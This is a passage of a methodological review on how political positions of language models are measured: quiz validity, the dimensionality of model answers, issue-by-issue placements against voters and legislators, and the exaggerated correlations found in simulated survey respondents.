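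Sakhawat and colleagues used a multitrait–multimethod analysis, which measures several traits with several instruments, to test whether the quizzes measure the same things. Scores for the same trait from different instruments should correlate strongly, and more strongly than scores for different traits, even when those come from the same instrument. If two economic scales from different quizzes barely correlate, at least one of them is measuring something other than economic views. If the economic and social scales of one quiz correlate more strongly than scales of the same trait from different quizzes, part of that correlation comes from the quiz, for example from a model's habit of agreeing with statements.

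The reported average correlations fit this pattern: 0.82 for the same trait in different quizzes, 0.34 for different traits in the same quiz, and 0.18 for different traits in different quizzes. The gap between the last two figures suggests that sharing a quiz raises correlations somewhat. The 0.82 probably overstates how well the quizzes agree. Every correlation in that average was statistically significant, so it can't include the pairing of the Political Compass's social axis with the authority scale, which failed badly.

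The Political Compass's economic scores correlated at 0.92 with those of 8Values and 0.91 with those of SapplyValues. These figures appear to come from the seven models under ten phrasings each, because the p-values fit 70 rows but are far too small for 26 respondents. If so, they depend heavily on Grok 4.1 Fast. The published averages for the other 26 models give correlations of only about 0.71 with 8Values and 0.53 with SapplyValues. Without Grok 4, the outlier in that set, the correlations fall to 0.60 and 0.37.

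The Political Compass's scoring may contribute to the weak agreement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs the scoring and finds that the economic axis uses far fewer propositions than the social axis, so each one has more weight. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves a model's score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one. The standard deviation of the 26 models' economic scores is only about 1.4 points, so reversing one answer can move a model by most of a standard deviation.

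The result for the social axis is firmer. The axis correlated at 0.72 with cultural progressivism on SapplyValues, with both scales scored in the same direction, and at only 0.03 with authority. The corresponding figures for the 26 models are 0.64 and 0.05, so the result doesn't depend on the smaller sample. Noise in the authority scale can't explain the near-zero correlation with authority. If 73% of the scale's variance is reliable, noise would shrink a correlation by only about 15%.

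A likely reason is that many of the quiz's non-economic propositions concern abortion, sex, child-rearing and abstract art, and relatively few concern state power. A model that scores as "libertarian" may therefore be culturally progressive without leaning either way on authority. Sakhawat and colleagues did not give the quizzes to people, so the mismatch could come from the Political Compass rather than from language models.

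The table gives the correlation across models between each quiz's economic scale and its social or cultural one, calculated from the same published averages. A positive value means that models further to the economic left also tend to be more libertarian or progressive.

| Scales compared | All 26 models | Without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass: economic and social | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 8Values: economic equality and societal progress | 0.43 | 0.63 |
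| SapplyValues: economic and cultural progressivism | 0.21 | 0.49 |

All the correlations are positive, as Ibrahim and colleagues found among Americans (0.70) but not in the median country (about zero). This is the best evidence in these studies that models differ partly along a left–right axis. But the strength of the pattern depends on the quiz. Economic scores account for about 42% of the variance in social scores on the Political Compass, but only 4% on SapplyValues. The strength also depends on Grok 4, which is the closest of the 26 models to the economic centre on the Political Compass and one of the most socially libertarian.

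Sakhawat and colleagues also argue for using more than two dimensions because models form more distinct clusters on the four 8Values scales than on the two Political Compass axes, but their results support this only when the models are divided into two clusters. In that case, the silhouette score, which is higher when respondents are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one, is 0.42 on 8Values and 0.34 on the Political Compass. With three to nine clusters, the Political Compass scores higher. How distinct the clusters are is also a separate question from how many axes the models differ on.

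### A dominant component in psychological questionnaires

The largest first component found among models alone comes from questionnaires that are mostly not about politics. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires covering personality, emotion, thinking styles, well-being and values. A few relate to politics, including scales for right-wing authoritarianism, social dominance and moral foundations.

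The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, a weighted sum of the answers based on the questionnaire's first factor, and ran a component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models and 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0%, and the first five together 74.0%. In a table of pure noise that size, the largest component would explain about 8%, so neither of the first two is likely to be due to chance. When the researchers asked models to answer in terms of whatever in their own functioning was analogous to the human experience in the question, the first component appeared again and explained 41.3%.

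The 47.1% applies to the scores, not to the models' individual answers. Reducing a questionnaire to one score removes much of the noise, but also any other dimensions the questionnaire has. The first factor accounted for roughly 20% of the variance in answers to the authoritarianism scale, 24% for moral foundations and 34% for social dominance. The main analysis therefore left out most of the variation in answers on the topics closest to politics.

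Questions can also produce a factor without measuring anything. One of the 45 questionnaires, Gavagai, asks about a made-up term and comes from the paper *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. Gavagai's first factor accounted for 28% of the variance in the models' answers.

To interpret the main component, Plisiecki and colleagues first tested whether a question's wording predicts how strongly its answers correlate with that component. Answers to questions about bodily symptoms and emotional distress tended to correlate more strongly, but wording explained only 7% of the differences in correlation between questions.

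Next, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human. If the component reflects how readily models ascribe experience to themselves, models should disagree less when they describe someone else. The variance between models fell by about 61% on a typical question. It fell most on a mix of items, many about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but some about persistence or appearance. The researchers then scored each model on its original answers, giving more weight to questions where disagreement had fallen most. This score correlated at 0.86 with the first component, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the score and the component are both calculated from the same original answers.

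In the last test, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 questions on six properties, and 289 of the questions could be matched to the component. Questions about inner life had higher correlations with the component, and questions where agreement would make a person look good had lower ones. Both relationships held when the researchers controlled for the other properties, and social desirability had the larger effect (−0.41 in standardised units, against 0.23 for inner life). Models at one end of the component therefore more readily endorse statements about having experiences and less readily give answers that would reflect well on a person.

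Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variance in how strongly questions correlate with the component, leaving most of it unexplained. This figure describes differences between questions, so it does not show how much of the difference between models is explained by inner experience and social desirability.

The evidence that the component is not political is indirect. Political statements usually express a belief or judgement about other people or the world. One of the six ratings measured how far a question does this, and it had almost no relationship with the component (−0.05). But the judges agreed only moderately on that rating, and nobody rated the questions for political content or tested a left–right interpretation.

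This component may still affect political scores. For some Political Compass propositions, most readers would find one answer offensive, such as agreeing that one's own race has "many superior qualities". If models differ in how strongly they avoid answers that look bad, their scores on such propositions will correlate across models, and the resulting axis could be mistaken for a political one. Giving the same models both the quizzes and the psychological questionnaires would show how much the two axes overlap.

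The choice of questions also affects how many factors appear. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports five factors from items written for language models instead of people. The items were written to cover several separate traits, so finding several factors is less surprising than it would be with a general survey.

### Too little variation

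Models cluster tightly on political questions, which makes any axis between them hard to detect, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose two scales measure the same political trait, and each adds random error with a variance of 1. In a population where the trait has a variance of 9, the scales correlate at 9/10 = 0.9. Among respondents whose positions are only a third as spread out, the trait has a variance of 1, and the same scales correlate at 1/2 = 0.5. The correlation falls because error, though no larger than before, now makes up half of the variance in each scale's scores.

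Language models' answers span a narrow range in Barmettler's Swiss data. He measured agreement between two respondents as 100% minus the average squared difference between their answers, expressed as a percentage of the largest possible squared difference. Agreement was 92.3% among nineteen models, each from a different family, and 88.6% among politicians from the same party. The variance among models was therefore about two-thirds of the variance within a party. Finding the main axis of Swiss politics from one party's members would be difficult, and finding it from models alone is harder because their answers vary even less.

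The differences between models may also be shrinking. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' training data overlaps.

A weak or missing left–right component among models could therefore mean that the models differ in many unrelated ways, or that they hold nearly the same position on a left–right axis that would be obvious in a more varied group. Adding respondents whose positions are further from the models' widens the range, but those respondents can then determine the axis, as the simulated politicians probably did in the analysis by Mazeika and colleagues.

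### Too few independent respondents

The samples in these studies contain many related models, which are not independent respondents. Of the 26 models that took all three quizzes ten times, eight came from OpenAI, four from Meta and three from Google. The 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues used came from 16 developers and included three successive versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

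A correlation across models can be much less certain when the models have a lot in common. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.83. If the 26 carry only as much information as ten independent models, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.91. No one knows how many independent models the 26 are equivalent to, since developers rarely disclose what their models have in common.

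Running a model repeatedly measures that model more precisely but does not add respondents. Sakhawat and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights are public, on cultural progressivism. They counted 110 observations in each group, but these came from ten runs each of only 11 models. The difference between the groups is 12.5 times its standard error when every run is counted, but only about four times when each model is counted once. Closed models still score as more progressive, but with far less certainty. The factor analysis in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* has a similar limitation. It uses 15 runs to find the factors and another 15 to confirm them, which shows that the factors are stable for those 25 models but not that they would appear in others.

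Keeping only one model per developer would be a crude remedy. Models from the same company can be very different. On the main component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, scores ran from about −10 to 8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3. Models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same text, and keeping one per developer would not remove that overlap.

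## Does a single model take the same side on every issue?

Researchers compare one model's positions across issues to see whether a left-leaning model leans left on everything, because an analysis across models can't show this. The main evidence comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who tested 31 models in 2025 and 43 in a 2026 revision of their study. Most of the models lean left overall, but 34 of the 39 with usable scores are to the right of the median American voter on at least one issue.

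### Moderate beside legislators, liberal beside voters

The 2025 version gave each model three roles. As a member of the House of Representatives, it voted on 495 bills; as a Supreme Court justice, it decided 59 cases; and as a voter, it answered the 46 policy questions of the Cooperative Election Study. Each time, the model had to pick a permitted answer, such as "support" or "oppose". The researchers then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices and voters.

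The models looked moderate compared with legislators but liberal compared with voters. They fell between the two parties on the main NOMINATE axis, and most also fell between the liberal and conservative blocs of the Supreme Court. On the voter scale, strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The two most liberal models, GPT-4o and Gemma 27B, were further left than the average strong Democrat, and the two most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

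The conclusion changes partly because legislators take their own side more consistently than voters do. The median legislator votes with their party's majority about 95% of the time, while a typical strong partisan in the voter survey takes their own side on about 81% of questions. A respondent who gives the liberal answer 82% of the time is therefore a strong partisan among voters but would be a moderate in Congress.

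The questions also differ in how clearly they show a political side. A survey question about banning assault rifles makes it obvious, but the description of a bill or court case often doesn't. Aldahoul and colleagues use this difference to explain why the models' votes scatter. A respondent who tossed a coin on every case would also end up near the middle of the court. The models often disagreed with both blocs on cases that the real justices decided unanimously, which a centrist justice would rarely do.

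Most models, however, gave largely the same verdicts when the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options. The median agreement across the 31 models was 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the models decide cases consistently, but in a way that has little to do with the division between liberal and conservative justices. They may be responding to the legal merits, or to how the researchers summarised each argument.

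On the second NOMINATE axis, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret this axis as civil rights and social justice, but that is doubtful for recent Congresses, because civil rights votes now fall on the main axis and the second explains little more of how members vote. The models may be at the edge of the second axis simply because they vote unlike either party.

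### The issues on which models change sides

For the 2026 revision, the researchers scored each model separately on eight issues. They ran a component analysis of voters' answers on each issue and rescaled the result so that the average strong Democrat scores 0 and the average strong Republican scores 1. They left out four of the 43 models because of refusals, unstable answers or sensitivity to the order of the options. The table summarises the published scores of the other 39 on the 2022 survey.

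| Issue | Median voter | Median model | Models to the right of the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | 1 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 | 4 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.12 | 11 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 16 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 | 17 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 | 20 |

The models lean strongly liberal on spending and healthcare but show no liberal lean on guns and abortion, where the median model is very close to the median voter. Only GPT-4o is level with or to the left of the average strong Democrat on all eight issues. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores −0.24 on spending and −0.21 on healthcare, but 0.70 on abortion and 1.05 on guns, which puts it slightly to the right of the average strong Republican. Mistral Large is further left than strong Democrats on immigration (−0.46) but close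 to strong Republicans on policing (0.84). Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE has the most liberal score of all the models on climate (−0.65) and the most conservative on policing (1.45).

These scores are coarse because each issue has only four to eight questions. On immigration, which has four questions, 20 models score exactly 0.00, nine score 0.50 and four score 0.94. A single changed answer therefore seems to shift a model about half the distance between the parties, enough to move it past the median voter.

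A score beyond a party's average is also less extreme than it sounds. Unless every strong Democrat gives the liberal answer to every healthcare question, their average falls short of the liberal end of the scale, and anyone who gives all the liberal answers is to the left of that average. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, −0.21, presumably because they gave the same four answers, and many individual strong Democrats must have given those answers too.

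The 2024 edition of the survey used different questions, so it offers a partial check. Five models scored above 1 on guns in 2022 (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok 3, Grok 4, Phi 4 and Phi 3.5 MoE), and all five scored at least 0.99 on the 2024 scale for guns and policing. Departures on abortion were less stable. Claude 4.6 Sonnet went from 0.70 to −0.21 and Falcon 3 from 1.23 to 0.50. Some models therefore have a conservative streak on guns that appears in both editions, but an apparent streak on abortion may depend on which questions the survey asked that year.

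The revision leaves two of the 2025 version's examples out of its breakdown. One is Mistral Nemo, the earlier version's main example of a mixed model, which was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but conservative on guns and police. The other is Llama 3.2 1B, which had been among the most conservative models in all three comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the answer options on the 2022 survey, Llama 3.2 1B's answers were no more consistent than chance.

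The models' answers also depend on the role they are given. Every score in the table comes from a model pretending to be an American voter. When the researchers reworded that instruction, the models' agreement with their original answers averaged 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. When the models answered as language models instead, agreement averaged 0.62, even with the models that refused most of the questions left out. The breakdown therefore partly reflects how models portray a voter.

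Earlier work in Europe also found that a model's side depends on the issue. In *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), Ceron and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on statements from seven European countries' voting-advice questionnaires, which help citizens find the party closest to their views. They sorted the statements by policy area and checked whether a model's stance stayed the same after rewording. Larger models were more reliable. These models leaned left on the environment, the welfare state and social freedoms, leaned right on law and order, and had no consistent stance on migration or foreign policy. The American results are partly similar, with models varying widely on immigration and a minority taking conservative positions on policing.

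A more recent study suggests that stability also varies by issue. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 politically sensitive issues with five prompting techniques. The models often took opposing stances, and some positions shifted with the prompt while others did not. A model's apparent mix of left and right can therefore include both firm positions and positions that a different prompt would reverse.

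### What the inconsistency score measures

Aldahoul and colleagues summarise each respondent's mixture of answers in one number. They code every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, then take the variance of the respondent's answers. As noted earlier, the variance of such answers is v = 1 − m², where m is their mean. If p is the share of answers on the respondent's more common side, the mean is 2p − 1, ignoring its sign. Solving for p gives

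p = (1 + √(1 − v)) / 2

The average model has a variance of 0.60. The square root of 1 − 0.60 is about 0.63, so a model with that variance gives about (1 + 0.63)/2, or 82%, of its answers on one side. The table shows the other published variances converted in the same way. For bills and court cases, the two sides are the positions held by the majority of each party or bloc.

| Respondent | Questions | Variance | Share on the more common side |
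|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | Voter survey | 0.60 | 82% |
| Strong partisans | Voter survey | 0.61 | 81% |
| Weak partisans | Voter survey | 0.75 | 75% |
| Median voter | Voter survey | 0.79 | 73% |
| Median model | Bills | 0.66 | 79% |
| Median legislator | Bills | 0.19 | 95% |
| Median model | Court cases | 0.99 | 55% |
| Median justice | Court cases | 0.30 | 92% |

On the voter survey, models are about as consistent as strong partisans and more consistent than most voters. The absolute difference is modest. Out of 46 questions, the average model gives about 38 answers on its usual side, and the median voter gives about 34.

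The original title of Aldahoul and colleagues' study called language models "often politically extreme", "usually ideologically inconsistent", and persuasive when users only want information. The study's results don't support inconsistency as a general claim. Even the 2025 text reports that models are on average significantly more consistent than voters, and that only two are less consistent than the median voter. Models are "usually inconsistent" only in comparison with legislators and justices. The revision overstates that contrast too, by describing the models as essentially split 50/50 between the parties on most bills and cases. A variance of 0.99 means a nearly even split, but a variance of 0.66 means a split of 79 to 21.

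The claim that models are "often extreme" rests on comparisons with party averages, and a model can exceed those averages by giving one-sided answers to a few questions. The revision's larger, pre-registered experiment also undercuts the last claim in the title, because models that discussed a policy without being told to argue a side had no detectable effect on people's views.

A more basic problem is that the score depends only on the respondent's mean answer. Saying that models are as consistent as strong partisans therefore means only that they give liberal answers about as often as strong Democrats do, which the voter scale had already shown.

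A libertarian might oppose taxes and gun control but support abortion rights and limits on the police. All four answers follow from the principle that the state should leave people alone, but two count as conservative and two as liberal. Their variance is 1, the highest possible, while someone who flipped a coin for each of 46 answers would score about 0.98 on average. The measure counts answers as consistent only if they fall on the same side of the left–right axis, so it can't show whether that axis is the correct one. It would also give misleading results for people in most of the world, since economic and social views are almost uncorrelated in the median country.

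Aldahoul and colleagues also use a second measure, based on an item response model, but it has the same limitation. It uses the uncertainty in a respondent's estimated position. As before, let the log-odds that a respondent at position x says yes to question j be aⱼx + bⱼ, and let yⱼ be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. As a function of x, the probability of a full set of answers is proportional to

exp(x Σ aⱼyⱼ) / Π (1 + exp(aⱼx + bⱼ))

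The estimated position and its uncertainty depend on the answers only through the weighted total Σ aⱼyⱼ. Two people who answer every question and have the same total therefore get the same position and uncertainty, even if one follows the axis closely and the other is liberal on half the issues and conservative on the rest. The uncertainty mainly reflects where a respondent is on the axis. The revision counts a more precise estimate as a sign of more inconsistency, because the survey's questions give the most precise estimates for people in the middle.

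Tuning appears to lower the variance score. In an exploratory comparison of three models, the base versions scored between 0.77 and 1.00 and the tuned versions between 0.57 and 0.67. But the score can't distinguish mixed opinions from guesswork, so a high score for a base model doesn't show that it has any opinions.

### Three ways to look moderate

Political scientists face the same ambiguity with voters who give both liberal and conservative answers. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, distinguish three kinds of such voters. Some hold centrist views on most issues. Others have no real opinions or aren't paying attention to the survey. Still others hold firm views that don't fit the left–right axis, such as wanting both to raise taxes for Social Security and to abolish Medicare.

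Centrists can look inconsistent because of how surveys ask questions. A centrist might oppose raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and also oppose cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. The two answers express a single moderate view, but their variance is 1.

Fowler and colleagues fitted a model that assigns each respondent to whichever of three types best predicts their answers. Respondents of the first type follow an ordinary item response model with a single left–right axis. Those of the second type all have the same probability, λⱼ, of saying yes to question j, whatever they said about other issues. Those of the third type say yes to each question with probability 0.5. The data came from surveys of more than 280,000 Americans between 2012 and 2018, along with a smaller survey with 133 policy questions. About 73% of respondents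 fell into the first type. Fowler and colleagues concluded that many people who give mixed answers are real centrists, and reported that answers to a pair of minimum-wage questions fit this classification.

In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue that the method produces this result almost regardless of what voters think. The method can place voters of the first type anywhere along a line, but it has to place all voters of the second type at a single point. Most people with unusual views are closer to some part of the line than to that point. If the point falls on libertarian views, for example, people with the opposite combination of views fit best in the middle of the line, and the method counts them as centrists.

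One test of the method used simulated respondents whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated, mixed with others whose views were partly or wholly ideological. The method labelled three-quarters of the unrelated group as left–right ideologues, and it was about twice as likely to call members of this group moderates as members of the other groups. Another test simulated voters who were all of a single type but whose answers had the same correlations as those in the real surveys. The method still assigned about as many of them to the left–right type as it had in the real data.

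The reply seriously weakens the 73% figure, but it doesn't by itself show that voters with mixed views hold strong ones. A 2016 study by Broockman provides better evidence of this. It offered people a range of policies on each issue, and only 18% supported something more moderate than both parties on the typical issue. People with mixed views were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter on public opinion, describes a similar result from Blue Rose Research, which asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and used a language model to group the answers. Most self-described moderates fell into left-wing, right-wing, affordability-focused or anti-system groups instead of a centrist one. This evidence is less direct because it concerns the parties people want, not their positions on particular policies.

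The dispute affects how to read the comparison between models and legislators. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) argues that ideology scores measure how often someone's preferred policies are liberal or conservative, not how moderate those policies are. On his analysis, legislators are about as moderate as citizens. Likewise, a model's score between the parties in Congress shows only that the model sides with each of them some of the time.

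To separate the three types, Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering a graded scale of options on each issue, since a yes-or-no answer cannot show that a view is moderate, and asking the same questions at several points in time. Researchers could then split a person's answer into a part that left–right position predicts, a stable part that it doesn't predict, and a part that changes over time.

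Such surveys cost much less to run on models than on people. They would be most useful on guns and abortion, where the median model is close to the median voter. A score of 0.36 on six gun questions could come from a model whose answers support modest restrictions and oppose sweeping ones, or from one whose answers support banning some weapons and deregulating others. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options are better tests than repeating the same questions, because researchers can set a model to give nearly the same output every time.

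## Do the issues collapse onto one axis when a model plays many people?

When one model answers a survey as many different people, researchers can compare the correlations between issues directly with those in real survey data. In most of these comparisons, the simulated people's opinions are more strongly correlated than real people's. The issues move towards a single axis, but much of that axis comes from the political label researchers put in the prompt.

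### How much a political label explains

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and prompted them to predict each person's answers. An American profile listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The researchers then measured how closely the answers followed each characteristic, using η² (eta-squared):

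η² = variation between group averages / total variation

An η² of 0 means that all groups have the same average answer, and 1 means that everyone in a group answers identically.

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in whether real Americans think it is better for men to work and women to look after the home. Among the simulated respondents, they explain 60–69%. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% among simulated respondents. In each of the seven political categories, between 13% and 24% of real Americans have "a great deal" of confidence in banks.

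Exaggeration this large can make unrelated issues fall onto one axis. If a label explains a share *a* of the variance in one question and a share *b* in another, the correlation it creates between them is at most √(*ab*). It reaches that maximum when the group averages on the two questions rise and fall together. For gender roles and banks, the maximum is about 0.04 among real people, or √(0.10 × 0.015), and about 0.66 among simulated ones, or √(0.65 × 0.67).

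These two questions are extreme cases. Across all pairings of a question with a characteristic in the American survey, the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. The simulated figures rest on only about 100 respondents per question, but chance can't explain the extreme cases, since random answers from 100 people in seven groups would give an η² of about 6%. The excess also remained when Chen and colleagues used Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't treat answers as numbers.

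The results for nationality are less secure. The World Values Survey sample had about 90 respondents per question. If they came from most of the survey's 63 countries, each country had only one or two respondents, and averages of so few people account for much of the variation whatever the model does.

Larger models did no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the effect of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys. The exaggeration didn't help the models predict individuals' answers either. On the American survey, predicting the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics was right 58.9% of the time, and no model beat that. On the World Values Survey, models that gave a single answer were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this method.

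Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four models, is also the one Mazeika and colleagues used to simulate politicians. It exaggerated ordinary citizens' politics, which adds to the suspicion that the 74% first component in their results is too large, although real politicians are more consistent than citizens.

### Flattening and caricature

Chen and colleagues call the simulated population a "caricature" and contrast this with the common complaint that models flatten groups. Their results contradict that complaint if "flattening" means that differences between groups disappear. But it can also mean that the people within each group become too similar, which can easily happen alongside caricature.

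Suppose three left-wing and three right-wing voters rate a policy from 0 to 10.

| Population | Left-wing voters | Right-wing voters | Total variance | Share explained by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6, 9 | 7.0 | 14% |
| Simulated, same averages | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Simulated, wider gap | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 4.7 | 86% |

In the middle row, both camps have the correct average, so the gap between them is still 2 points. The total variance is about a quarter of the real figure, and the label explains more than four times as large a share of it, only because the voters within each camp are more alike. In the bottom row, the gap has also doubled, to 4 points. The label explains 86% of the variance, and the total variance is still lower than among the real voters.

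In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured both changes. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of Americans who had taken one of three political surveys. The table shows the results for the survey about climate, banking rules, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the value among real respondents, so 1 would be a perfect match.

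| Statistic | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The middle two rows of the table roughly determine the last one. Suppose party explains 10% of the variance among real people, so the ratio of explained to unexplained variance is 1 to 9. GPT-6.1 Sol multiplies the gap between parties by 2.23 and the spread within them by 0.41. Variance scales with the square of these factors, so the ratio becomes about 30 to 9 and party explains 77%, close to the table's 7.56-fold increase. The wider gap (caricature) alone would have raised the share to 36%, and the narrower spread (flattening) alone to 40%, so the two contribute about equally.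 The total variance falls by about a third. Qwen also exaggerates the gap but keeps most of the variety within each party.

GPT-6.1 Sol is the most extreme on all four measures, but it answered each character's whole questionnaire at once, while the other two models answered each question separately. Seeing its earlier answers may have made the later ones more consistent.

Models also understate how much people within a country differ. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave 11 models, and five versions fine-tuned on World Values Survey data, descriptions of survey respondents from 12 countries. The most accurate fine-tuned model kept half of the human standard deviation (a quarter of the variance). For Nigeria it kept 11% of the standard deviation, compared with 70–87% for the Western countries in the sample. The model's overall accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 52.6% for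 always giving each question's most common answer. A model can therefore score fairly well by giving everyone in a country that country's typical answers.

### An axis that depends on the prompt

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave models from three families the same political choices that real people had faced. Adults in Chile (1,991), France (843) and Brazil (434) had each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. For every choice, the model received the person's age, sex and position on a numbered left–right scale, and had to pick one of the same two proposals.

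The researchers fitted a two-dimensional map of people and proposals to each set of choices. They then rotated and rescaled each model's map to match its proposals as closely as possible to those on the human map. On the aligned maps, the variance among simulated people was 0.4–10.5% of the variance among real people in the main comparisons. It was also lower than the human variance in all 270 repeated fits, which checked whether the result depended on the mapping program's random starting point.

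These percentages probably overstate the loss of variety. When two maps have little in common, the best fit shrinks one of them towards a point, which pulls the simulated people closer together along with the proposals. If two maps of equal size correlate at 0.3 after the best rotation, the alignment multiplies distances by 0.3 and variance by 0.09, even if the simulated population is as varied as the real one. The human and model maps for Chile had little in common, as the distances between proposals on the two maps correlated at only 0.02 to 0.14. The narrow spreads that Ziaei and Bang and colleagues found are better evidence of flattening, because they come directly from the answers.

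The short profiles also limit variety. They leave out occupation, so a farmer and a civil servant who are both 40-year-old men at the same point on the scale have identical profiles. With the temperature set to remove randomness, the model makes the same choice for both men whenever it is given the same pair of options in the same order.

Even so, political leaning was easy to predict from the simulated choices. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia trained a classifier to predict whether Chilean participants placed themselves on the left or the right, using basic demographics and map position. It was correct 67.4% of the time for real people and 92.5% for the characters played by Qwen3 32B, the model whose choices made this easiest to predict. But those characters made the same choice as their human counterparts only 52.3% of the time, little better than chance.

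The classifier was recovering information that the prompt had supplied. When the researchers removed the left–right position from the profile, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 52.2% and 55.9% for all three models tested this way, below the 57.3% it would have reached by always guessing the larger camp. Given only age and sex, these models did not sort Chileans into political camps.

The classifier can be highly accurate even if the model has left and right reversed, because it only needs the two camps to choose differently. To check the direction, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia estimated how much more popular each proposal was on one side than on the other, then correlated the differences among real people with those among simulated people. For Qwen3 32B in Chile the correlation was −0.44, so its left-wing characters tended to favour what real right-wingers favoured. The prompt had given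 a number on the scale without saying which end was left.

Adding "extreme left" and "extreme right" in the local language to the ends of the scale changed 28% of the model's choices in Chile, 21% in France and 22% in Brazil. The correlation rose from −0.44 to 0.41 in Chile, from 0.49 to 0.83 in France and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. Agreement with individual people rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points. In Chile, the differences between the camps were now about 2.7 times as large as among real people, and the variance on the map fell further, from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human figure. The researchers chose this test and this model after seeing the earlier results, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

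But unlabelled scales cause the same problem elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 questions as respondents from 30 countries in the European Social Survey. On some questions, the models ranked countries backwards until the prompt named the ends of the scale. Nationality also had much the same effect as the political label did in Chile. With only age, birth year and gender in the profile, simulated and real country averages had a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent improvement.

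### Too much correlation, or the wrong kind

Across all the models and surveys that Bang and colleagues tested, simulated people's answers on different issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Suppose every pair of questions in a 12-question survey correlates at 0.15 among real people. The first component then explains 22% of the variance. Multiplying the correlations by 1.6 raises that share to 30%, and multiplying by 4.6 raises it to 72%. A survey with no dominant axis among real people could therefore look nearly one-dimensional in a simulated population.

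Making the answers more random reduces the correlations, but it does so by making each character inconsistent rather than making the characters different from one another. Real people's opinions are loosely connected and still fairly stable. When the same Americans answered one of the surveys again ten days later, 8.1% of their answers had crossed the midpoint of the scale. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and invented life stories. With these changes, 15–18% of Qwen's answers crossed the midpoint when the same character answered twice.

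Their alternative, latent-predisposition personas, adds stable personal differences to each profile. Each character gets a level of interest in politics, priorities among six basic values, and an instruction for each issue, such as to be somewhat more conservative on climate than people with similar politics. Characters who rarely follow politics differ from their party's positions more often, consistent with Converse's claim about constraint. The researchers then make each character's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match published results for the whole public and for each party.

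With Qwen on the survey about climate and taxes, correlations between different issues fell to 1.10 times the human level, compared with a ratio of 1.06 between two separate samples of real people. Qwen's answers were also 95% as reliable as people's. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same reliability, their method reproduced the correlations best on all three surveys with both Qwen and Gemma, though with larger errors than a second human sample would have. With GPT-6.1 Sol, their method worked better than the alternative only when they adjusted the totals for the public as a whole rather than for each party.

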